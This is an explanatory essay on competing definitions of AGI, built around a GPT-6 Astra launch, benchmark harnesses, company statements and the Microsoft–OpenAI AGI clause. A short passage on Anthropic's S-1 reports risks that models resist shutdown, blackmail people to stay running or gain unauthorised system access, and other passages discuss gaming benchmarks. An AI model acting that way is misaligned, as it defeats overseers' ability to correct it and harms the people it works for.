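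ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike much of what people learn, the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, so success at them is evidence about only a small part of human skills. When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, which Astra did not fully manage.

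ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, nevertheless wrote in a statement for OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". The two statements are compatible because ARC Prize designs its tests to find gaps between AI and people. A low score reveals a gap, but a high score shows only that this particular gap has closed, just as passing a driving theory test doesn't show that someone can drive.

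### Astra under the other definitions

The most relevant evidence for the Charter's definition comes from tests of office and computer work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent at operating a computer, 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent at automating workflows with several steps. It took about 40 minutes per task on the computer operation test, compared with 75 for its predecessor. These results suggest that Astra is more autonomous than earlier models, but they don't show that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The tests also leave out nearly all physical work.

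Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for Astra, so we can only guess its total. But one serious weakness is enough to miss their pass mark, and Astra, like GPT-5, may be unable to store new long-term memories. It can apparently learn the rules of a game while playing it, but the research firm Forrester reports that it loses what it learned when the session ends.

Forrester was the most prominent independent firm to classify Astra as AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, it applied criteria it had published in August 2025, which require a system to teach itself, collaborate and build tools. It judged that Astra barely met the first of four stages, "competent AGI". Because Forrester published the criteria in advance, it is hard to accuse it of choosing them to fit Astra. But the first stage only requires a system to act effectively "within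 a specific domain under close supervision", which is a weak requirement for something called general. Google DeepMind's "Competent" level requires much more breadth. Forrester also sells advice about AI, and its article ends by inviting clients to book a session.

The table applies these definitions and some of the others to Astra. Only ARC Prize and Forrester published their own verdicts; the rest are inferences from the available evidence.

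| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Success in one set of unfamiliar games | None, because the formula has no pass mark |
| ARC Prize, following Chollet | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | AGI not shown |
| Morris and colleagues | Strong at many tasks, but no agreed set of tasks | Depends on the tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probable weakness in long-term memory | Probably not AGI |
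| OpenAI's Charter | Better at computer work; little evidence on other work | AGI not shown |
| Bennett | No evidence that it adapts as generally as a human scientist | AGI not shown |
| Forrester | Builds tools; learns within a session; collaborates unreliably | AGI, "barely competent" |

These verdicts mostly rely on the same facts. Forrester cites the same figures as ARC Prize, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. It accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, and singles out Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Marcus had responded to Huang by citing ten difficult and varied tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. The two had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. The definition and the ten-task test are both stricter than Forrester's standard, but both predate Astra.

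### Hidden parameters

Definitions disagree about the same system partly because most of them leave choices open, such as which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, adds tools and memory to these choices when she questions OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*.

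The choice of humans matters even on a test as carefully designed as ARC-AGI-3. Its baseline is the median among players who completed a level, so it excludes anyone who gave up. ARC Prize would have made the baseline easier to beat by including those people, and probably harder by recruiting expert puzzle-solvers. Either choice would be reasonable, but each would measure a different aspect of human ability.

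The choice of tasks matters for a similar reason. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to solve new problems efficiently and leaves out much of human intelligence. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such gaps may not matter to someone deciding whether Astra can replace an accountant, but they should count in judging whether it has the full range of human abilities.

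Reliability is easy to overlook because test results are usually averages. Suppose a system gets each step of an office task right 95 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. If the task has ten independent steps, the system's chance of completing it correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. A tester who checks each step separately might rate the system as good as a careful clerk, while an employer who needs the whole task done without supervision would find that it fails about four times in ten.

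The hardest question is whether a system's tools count as part of the system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a language model that is mediocre at chess but can download and run a chess program. The model is then superhuman at chess only if the tester counts using the program as part of the model's ability.

Astra's two scores present the same problem. The argument for the higher score is that people keep their memories between moves, so a test that removes most of the model's train of thought may understate what it can do. OpenAI argued this before Astra's launch in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument for the lower score is that a uniform interface allows comparison between models from different companies, whereas a specialised harness may solve part of the task itself.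 According to TNW, a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Anyone who thinks that 99.9 percent makes Astra an AGI should therefore say the same of Opus 5 with Nvidia's harness.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run code, and Astra built small software libraries to solve the games. Forrester relied on those libraries when it credited Astra with building tools. ARC Prize cautioned that this tested the model together with its tools, whereas the human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

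It can even be unclear which system people are judging. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe fluids. The AGI Society notes that, by OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The result is therefore weaker evidence that Astra can do original science than it might seem. Someone who treats both models as "OpenAI's AI" will have a higher opinion of Astra than someone who judges it alone.

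Even a definition that fixed all these details could give an unstable verdict if a system scored close to the threshold. TNW, citing an investigation by *Fortune*, reports that five of the figures in OpenAI's launch announcement changed after publication. One of them, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of difficult mathematics problems, went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. With a pass mark of 80 percent, these changes could have reversed the verdict twice in one day.

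### Jagged profiles and the choice of weights

Hidden parameters cause more trouble because AI systems are much better at some things than others, and a new model can improve in some areas while getting worse in others. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Astra did much better than its predecessor at long professional tasks. TNW reports that Astra's score fell by about as much on another test, which weights tasks by their economic importance. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Astra scored 61, the same as its predecessor.

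Reweighting GPT-5's abilities moved its total by only a few points, but for some systems the choice of weights can change whether they count as AGI. The table below compares two imaginary systems, one with uneven abilities and one with even abilities. Scores are out of 100, and a system needs a weighted average of 70 to count as AGI.

| Ability | Jagged system | Even system | Weighting A | Weighting B |
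|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving unfamiliar problems | 95 | 72 | 50% | 20% |
| Doing office work | 80 | 72 | 30% | 30% |
| Retaining what it learns | 20 | 72 | 20% | 50% |

Under weighting A, the jagged system scores 47.5 + 24 + 4 = 75.5 and passes. Under weighting B, it scores 19 + 24 + 10 = 53 and fails. The even system scores 72 under both. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the jagged system counts as AGI and which system scores higher, although nobody disputes what either can do.

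Someone might choose weighting A because solving unfamiliar problems seems central to intelligence. An employer might prefer B, since a worker who forgets every lesson needs constant supervision. More testing won't show which weighting is correct, because testers choose the weights based on what they care about.

One way to keep the choice of weights from changing the result is to require full marks in every area, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. A system that misses any points then fails, but few people would meet that standard.

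Another response is to add "jagged" to the term itself. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and AI, assessed Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model. His standard for AGI was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. This leaves out physical work and, as he acknowledges, most actual jobs. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or what he calls "jagged AGI".

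In his examples, Fable planned a business that would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had produced it. It also carried out an original study of how registration fees affect the number of new companies, which took less than an hour of his time and which he thought would have taken people months. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with new analysis and never cut anything. Fable also had not registered its hypotheses in advance, although he had asked it to. It could fix many of the problems in minutes once he pointed them out, but it had not noticed them itself.

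"Jagged AGI" describes such a system better than a plain yes or no, but it doesn't provide a threshold. It describes how uneven a system's abilities are and gives little indication of their level. Mollick applied the same label in 2025 to OpenAI's o3, which was much less capable than Fable 5.2.

### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

Legislators could define drink-driving by choosing a limit of 0.08, but a committee may not be able to settle every concept this way. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people endlessly dispute the proper use of concepts such as democracy and art, even when they understand them well. These concepts praise what they describe, so people with different political values, for example, want to apply the word "democratic" to different governments.

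Gallie set several conditions for such a concept, and AGI meets most of the important ones. The first, which Pennanen quotes, is that the concept "signifies or accredits some kind of valued achievement". The companies pursuing AGI value it as an achievement, and even people who dread it usually regard it as one. The achievement must also be complex, so that people can weigh its parts differently, as they do with memory and problem-solving. And the concept must be open to revision as circumstances change. ARC Prize, for example, has produced three generations of its test and is considering what the next should measure.

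The value judgments are clearest in the Charter's definition. Johnson asks why economic value should decide what counts as general intelligence, when this favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgment. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues more generally that people lack a shared definition of intelligence because their values conflict, and that which kinds of intelligence are worth building is a political and social question. On this view, people who disagreed with a committee's priorities would have good reason to reject its definition of AGI.

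AGI fits another of Gallie's conditions less well. Bowker (2026) explains in *When I say … essentially contested concept* that the disputants must share an original exemplar that each side claims to represent truly. Supporters of rival forms of democracy can appeal to the same history of popular revolts and reforms, but nobody has an undisputed example of AGI. The human mind is the obvious substitute, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it is general, and Legg and Hutter's formula does not refer to it.

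Marossi (2021) argues that Gallie meant his idea for a few political concepts, such as democracy and justice, where a dispute about the word reflects a wider disagreement about values. Some disputes about AGI are like this, including Johnson's. Others concern test design, such as whether a model may keep its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize dealt with that one by publishing both results with clear labels. Gallie's account explains why the dispute as a whole is unlikely to end, but applying it to every part would wrongly suggest that none of it can be resolved.

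### A framework for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones accepts only a partial fit with Gallie, and draws a practical conclusion from it. If better evidence can't be relied on to end the dispute, it helps to ask which definitions would be fit for a public ruling, such as a regulator's decision that a system is AGI. Aguilera Briones rates definitions low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
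- whether the definition requires breadth, fixed in advance
- whether it specifies if the system must act autonomously
- whether it specifies the people or standard for comparison
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who may change it. Aguilera Briones does not combine the ratings into a total, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is supposed to reveal.

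Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and Chollet's tie for the best ratings, each rating high on three criteria and partial on two. The Charter's definition rates partial on all five. The popular idea that AI is AGI once it beats people at many mental tasks is the weakest. It rates low on four criteria because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the people.

Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim can succeed if the claimant selects the tasks, so the comparison may be easy to win even though "well-educated adult" sounds demanding. The claim fails under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, who also compare AI with a well-educated adult but require the adult's whole range of abilities.

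The framework has serious limits, most of which its author acknowledges. One person chose the definitions, created the criteria, did all the scoring and wrote the claim being tested. Nobody has checked whether other evaluators would give the same ratings. The ratings also depend on what a definition is used for. A definition that is too vague for a regulator might still help researchers coordinate, and a safety rule might sensibly use one that triggers too early.

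Astra exposes another weakness in the framework, whose evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. At that time, low scores on ARC-AGI-2 were a simple reason to deny that AI had reached AGI by Chollet's standard. Astra's scores on the next version removed that reason, but ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. Aguilera Briones gave Chollet's definition the highest rating for testability, yet a nearly perfect result on one harness did not settle whether Astra was AGI. "Partial" would have been a fairer rating, because the test measures something precisely but has no agreed score at which AGI begins. Astra does support the framework's main prediction, since the disagreement continued even though capabilities improved dramatically.

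### Whether the arrival of AGI would be an event

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the number of definitions differently. They argue that people care about AGI because of its expected effects, such as mass unemployment, rapid growth or a shift in military power. But a definition has to refer to properties of the system, because those are what a tester can examine when it is released. Each definition therefore picks a property that is supposed to predict the effects, such as skill at office work or speed of learning.

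A system's effects depend on much more than the system itself. Before a company can benefit from a capable model, it may have to reorganise its work, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. Electricity and computers took decades to transform the economy for similar reasons. Two equally capable models could have very different effects if only one arrived in a country ready to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can tell on release day whether a system will be transformative, and that a meaningful verdict on AGI can come only afterwards.

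They expect no moment for AGI comparable to the first nuclear weapon. The weapon's builders knew from the explosion that they had succeeded, and its use soon affected the course of a war. Even Brockman framed his claim partly as something people might conclude about Astra when they looked back a few years later.

The strongest reply comes from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who compares AGI with the destination of someone driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The region has no boundary that everyone accepts, but a driver leaving Los Angeles still knows which way to go, and everyone agrees that she hasn't arrived. She and her passengers might start to argue about whether they have arrived when they reach Gilroy, at the region's southern edge, but by then the argument is a sign that they are close.

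Irving's comparison explains how a vague term could be useful for so long, which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not. Researchers in 2007 could tell without a definition that a chess program wasn't AGI, and that a program able to learn many different games would be a step towards it. The comparison also shows that "AGI" can refer to something even if nobody can say exactly where it begins, just as the Bay Area clearly includes San Francisco even though people can reasonably disagree about whether it includes Gilroy.

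The comparison works less well for jagged systems. A car is in one place at a time, while an AI system can be far past human level in mathematics and far short of it in retaining what it learns. Such a system has no single distance from AGI unless someone decides how much each ability counts. The disputed zone also seems to be very wide. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced AGI's arrival in 2023, when the best model was GPT-4, a far weaker system than Astra. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence about how far away AGI is.

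Narayanan and Kapoor better explain why passing a threshold, even an agreed one, might change little at first. If every researcher had accepted Forrester's definition, Astra would have become AGI on the day of its release, but an accountant's job would have been the same the next day. Their argument is weaker for consequences that do not depend on companies adopting the technology. A model that can break into well-defended computer systems is dangerous as soon as someone misuses it, and testers can check for that ability before release without deciding whether the model is AGI.

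## Why do AI companies avoid saying what would count as AGI?

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told The Verge that Meta would try to build general intelligence, but that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Other heads of AI companies have been similarly reluctant. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he disliked the term AGI because it was imprecise and had picked up too much hype from science fiction, and that he preferred "powerful AI". In February 2025 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His benchmark was the world economy growing by 10 percent a year.

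Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has commented on the term more often than any of them, and his remarks are hard to reconcile. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasted this remark with OpenAI's earlier promise that AGI could "elevate humanity". A month later, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". He preferred OpenAI's five-level scale, which runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and said that you could find people who would call each level AGI. The next day he wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He did not specify in the post which traditional understanding he meant, as enlightenedspectator, a newsletter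 that compiled a chronology of OpenAI's definitions, points out.

Altman has been much more consistent in criticizing the term "AGI" than in saying whether AGI exists. When CNBC asked him about AGI in August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, he called it "not a super useful term" (Newsio, *Sam Altman now says AGI … is 'not a super useful term'*, 2025). He later suggested on the Big Technology podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. He also told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

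Jensen Huang did give a definition in spring 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that his standard was an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Listeners could tell what he was claiming, but few people would accept one lucky app as proof of abilities as broad as a human's.

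### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

The contradictions were clearest in the first week of September 2026. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the Sources podcast published an episode in which Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close. According to Information Age, he told the interviewer that a declaration of AGI would have no significance. But Axios reports that he told important customers at a preview of Astra that he expected the model to invent new things in a way that mattered, and called this "a very AGI-like thing".

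In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch and published the day after it, Brockman described AGI as "almost this blurry thing" that people define in their own ways. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He also praised Alan Turing for dealing with the same difficulty. Turing thought "intelligent" was too poorly defined to argue about, so he replaced the question with an operational definition, his imitation game. Brockman did not propose a similar replacement for AGI.

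At the press briefing on 3 September, Brockman went further. He still called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, whose report Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left it "up to the reader to decide", while TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes his own opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which appeared in headlines, including that of Fried's *"Welcome to the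 AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The journalists who reported that Brockman thought OpenAI had reached AGI had to define the term themselves. They used three different definitions, so readers could come away with different ideas of what he meant. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quoted the Charter's "most economically valuable work". The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans", the looser wording that OpenAI has also published. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI as a system that could do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is stricter than anything in the Charter.

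Brockman had come closer to stating a standard that spring, when he said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. He expected AI's abilities to remain uneven, but thought that within a couple of years it could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks in the computer-use test that OpenAI reported at its launch, so it probably did not meet even this description.

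Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus replied within hours, and Forrester quotes him as calling the post an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

### Does continuous progress make a threshold pointless?

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI gave its official explanation for treating AGI as less of an event. It said it used to imagine a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but had come to see the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". This changed how the company thought about safety. Developers can only rehearse for a single jump and treat today's weak systems with exaggerated caution, whereas continuous progress lets them learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

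Brockman told Fortune much the same in September, saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces. There is good evidence for this view. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced AGI in 2023 and Brockman did so in 2026, and neither date is obviously absurd, as we would expect if there was no sudden jump between them.

But a continuous scale can still have a threshold. Blood alcohol rises smoothly, and legislators set a limit because police and courts needed one. OpenAI also sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. Hacking ability improves by degrees, but OpenAI defined a "critical" level for cybersecurity because it wanted to treat models that reach it differently. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In the week of the launch, OpenAI named Astra as the first model to do so. It restricted Astra's most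 powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Gradual progress in AI is a good reason to expect that crossing the AGI threshold would change little overnight, but a weaker reason for having no threshold, especially for a company whose Charter made promises about what it would do as AGI approached.

### Would companies just train for the test?

Nadella's phrase "benchmark hacking" points to another problem. Suppose the industry agreed that a system was AGI once it scored 90 percent on a set of office tasks. Each company would have a strong incentive to train its models on similar tasks and build a harness suited to them. Scores would then rise faster than the models' general ability, so a score of 90 percent would come to indicate less general ability than it did when the industry chose it. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make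 it a target.

Something like this could happen with ARC-AGI-3. As Franzen notes, the perfect score Nvidia reported with its own harness covered only the 25 public environments, which a developer could study in advance. This does not mean Nvidia cheated.

The argument applies mostly to tests that are fixed and public. Test designers can keep questions private and replace them regularly, as ARC Prize does, or specify kinds of ability and let evaluators choose the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Companies also advertise their benchmark scores despite this worry. Altman described the ARC-AGI challenge as a "North Star" in the same January 2025 interview in which he called AGI a sloppy term. Astra's launch announcement opens with nearly perfect scores on mathematics, ARC-AGI-3 and a cybersecurity test. A company that thought benchmarks were too easy to game would have reason to be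 modest about its scores as well as about AGI.

Nadella's own test, 10 percent growth, would be much harder to game, but it would be slow to give a result and would depend on many things besides AI. Growth might reach 10 percent for a year because an economy was recovering from a recession, or stay low for a decade after an excellent AI arrived because companies were slow to adopt it. The test is better suited to measuring whether AI has transformed the economy than to classifying a system.

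### A pass mark can be expensive

Defining AGI is risky for a company when something else, such as a contract, depends on the definition. Under OpenAI's earlier agreements with Microsoft, Microsoft's rights would change if OpenAI reached AGI, so an official definition could have been used as evidence in a dispute worth billions of dollars.

The most direct evidence that this mattered comes from WIRED reporter Kylie Robison, who described an internal OpenAI paper about defining AGI that the company did not publish. According to TBPN Digest's *WIRED's Kylie Robison on the OpenAI AGI paper suppression* (2025), a summary of an interview with her, OpenAI cited its negotiations with Microsoft as the reason for withholding it. That account rests on WIRED's sources. OpenAI publicly described the document as an early attempt at terminology and not a scientific paper, which would be an innocent reason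 not to publish it.

The timing of Brockman's remarks also fits this explanation. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of OpenAI, notes that an amended agreement in April 2026 ended AGI's role in the company's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. Five months later, Brockman told reporters he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he himself mentioned that there was no longer a contractual trigger. He would plausibly have been more careful a year earlier, when AGI still had a role in those payments.

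The agreement with Microsoft probably explains some of OpenAI's caution before 2026, but not why other AI companies also avoid defining AGI. If the contract had been the main obstacle, OpenAI might have been expected to publish a definition once it was gone. Instead, Brockman made a claim about AGI and left his audience to define the term. Zuckerberg and Amodei were also reluctant to define it, and nothing public suggests that either had a similar contract to protect.

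OpenAI's Charter still commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a responsible project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. A precise definition would let outsiders judge when that promise applied. There is no direct evidence that this influenced anyone at OpenAI, but a company's lawyers would notice it.

### Money and recruits

Critics often suspect that companies keep the term vague because it helps them raise money. Toby Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term, but told Information Age that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which he said needs to achieve it to keep raising funds. OpenAI was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rebecca Johnson said in the same article that announcing an "AGI era" has a much larger commercial meaning than reporting a good test result. Siegler thinks Brockman saw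 no downside in using the term to market OpenAI, but Siegler himself expects the claim to feed a public backlash when people notice that their lives haven't changed.

These are inferences about motive, but executives have been more open about recruitment. Zuckerberg told The Verge in 2024 that it was important to communicate Meta's goal of general intelligence because many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. When Meta tried to hire OpenAI's researchers with enormous pay packages the following year, Robison thought that some of those who cared most about AGI might turn Meta down regardless of the money. If she was right, being associated with AGI can greatly help a company compete for researchers.

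All this is good evidence that the word "AGI" is useful, but much weaker evidence that its vagueness is. An investor might well prefer a company that could say exactly what it was building and when it had succeeded. Biotechnology companies, for example, raise large sums by promising to pass specific clinical trials. But a biotechnology company's share price can collapse in a day when a trial fails, and an AI company that hasn't defined a test for AGI avoids that danger. Vagueness also lets a backer who wants automated offices and a researcher who wants new physics support the same project.

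OpenAI's conduct in September fits this interpretation. Altman told a podcast audience that the term was irrelevant but described Astra to important customers as "AGI-like", and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era without a formal declaration. The company got the publicity without making a claim that anyone could refute. But the same statements could also have come from two executives who simply had different opinions and didn't coordinate much, which is plausible too given Altman's interviews.

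### Could a rival get there first?

A company that says what would count as AGI gives its competitors a chance to achieve it first. If OpenAI had announced in 2024 that AGI meant a certain score on a certain test, Anthropic or Google might have reached that score before OpenAI did and received the publicity. OpenAI would then have had to acknowledge that its rival had built AGI or explain why its own definition had been wrong.

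This is the least well supported of the explanations. It is an argument from incentives, and none of the executives quoted above offers it as a reason. Some of OpenAI's behaviour also counts against it. OpenAI published GDPval, its test of professional work, even though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results. That may have been easier because GDPval had no score labelled "AGI", and trailing a rival at drafting legal briefs is less embarrassing than losing the race to AGI, which OpenAI was founded to win.

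### Companies that do publish definitions

Google DeepMind shows that a leading AI company can be more specific. Its April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sensibly uses a percentile threshold from the company's *Levels of AGI* to specify which systems its safety plans are for. These are systems that perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

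DeepMind's researchers also see progress as gradual and face the same temptation to train their models for tests, so these two difficulties do not force a company to leave AGI undefined. Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind has a parent company that can fund it from advertising profits, so it has less need to impress outside investors. This fits the suspicion that money matters, but one comparison is not enough to establish it. DeepMind may have defined AGI simply because its co-founder Shane Legg has long been interested in defining intelligence.

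DeepMind hasn't given an operational definition of AGI either. Its paper *Levels of AGI* has no fixed set of tasks, so nobody outside the company can use it to prove that Google has or hasn't built AGI. The paper still commits the company to more than Zuckerberg's answer does.

Amodei is a less obvious exception. He rejects the term "AGI" but describes what he means by "powerful AI". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. It could spend days or weeks on a task without supervision, and its owners could run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought it might arrive as early as 2026. His description excludes many systems, such as one that needs help every few hours, however good its answers are. But he gave no test for being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, and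 that phrase has most of the same problems as "generally smarter than humans".

### What companies tell investors

Companies choose their words more carefully in documents they file with regulators. Executives can get into legal trouble for misleading investors on a podcast, but lawyers and auditors review a filing first. The rules are especially strict for the S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public. Investors who lose money can sue over an important false statement in an S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

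Annual reports are so far a poor place to check whether AGI is a well-defined business goal, though one might expect such a goal to appear in them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most associated with the term, were privately owned and did not publish annual reports. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its latest annual report came out before either of Huang's claims.

Anthropic's S-1, which became public on 26 October 2026, shows how an AI company describes its goals when its words carry legal risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages concern what could go wrong. The filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage that *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also highlights. It explains the danger mainly by describing what models might do, such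 as resist being shut down, blackmail people to stay in operation, or gain access to other companies' systems. An investor can understand these risks without knowing whether such a model would count as AGI.

The filing also discusses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic warns that flaws in one model could pass into the next and be hard to detect. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi, describes recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. His ten main conclusions don't include a definition of AGI. This is weak evidence, since the filing is long and may well use the term somewhere, but it suggests that the case for buying the shares doesn't depend on one. OpenAI was still preparing its offering when it launched Astra. Its prospectus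 would be a better test, because AGI is in OpenAI's mission statement and investors could reasonably ask what it means.

### The move to "superintelligence"

Several companies have adopted a grander term, "superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left and started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence, which he described as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". That summer Meta named its new research division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg began to promise "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people.

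Superintelligence probably appeals to companies partly because AGI has become less useful as a goal. It is hard to recruit people to build something that the company's president thinks it has already built, and superintelligence puts the goal back in the future. Altman told the Sources podcast that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they have reached AGI. Describing progress as a ramp also avoids the question of arrival, because a ramp has no particular point at which a company must announce that it has succeeded.

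Superintelligence is no easier to define. Altman suggested a definition on the Big Technology podcast: a system would be superintelligent if it could do a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a large scientific laboratory. This specifies the jobs and the human competitors, which is more than he has usually done for AGI. But nobody could run the comparison. Two presidents can't govern the same country over the same four years, and even if they could, voters would disagree about which did better.

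Altman doesn't always distinguish between these terms. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he listed "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" together when asked what the company was trying to build. In July 2026 he told one podcast that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6 was close to the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of the interview. The same month he told another podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. The singularity usually means a time when machines have overtaken human intelligence and are rapidly improving themselves, so most people who use the word would expect AGI to come first.

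## What happened when contracts depended on AGI?

From 2019 to 2026, agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI gave the term "AGI" legal consequences, so the companies were less free to leave its meaning open than an executive speaking on a podcast. The terms that would change Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI became known as the AGI clause. The companies rewrote these terms several times and then dropped them, without OpenAI ever declaring that it had built AGI.

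### A licence for everything short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's announcement (2019) described an AGI as a system that could match world experts in more fields than any one person could master, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This is much more demanding than the Charter's definition, since very few jobs require the skills of even one of those three.

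Microsoft and OpenAI's contract used the Charter's definition of AGI, changed only to refer to one system instead of several. OpenAI had written the definition to explain its mission as a non-profit, but a billion-dollar licence now depended on it. The 36-page agreement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item from The Verge, quotes the contract's definition.

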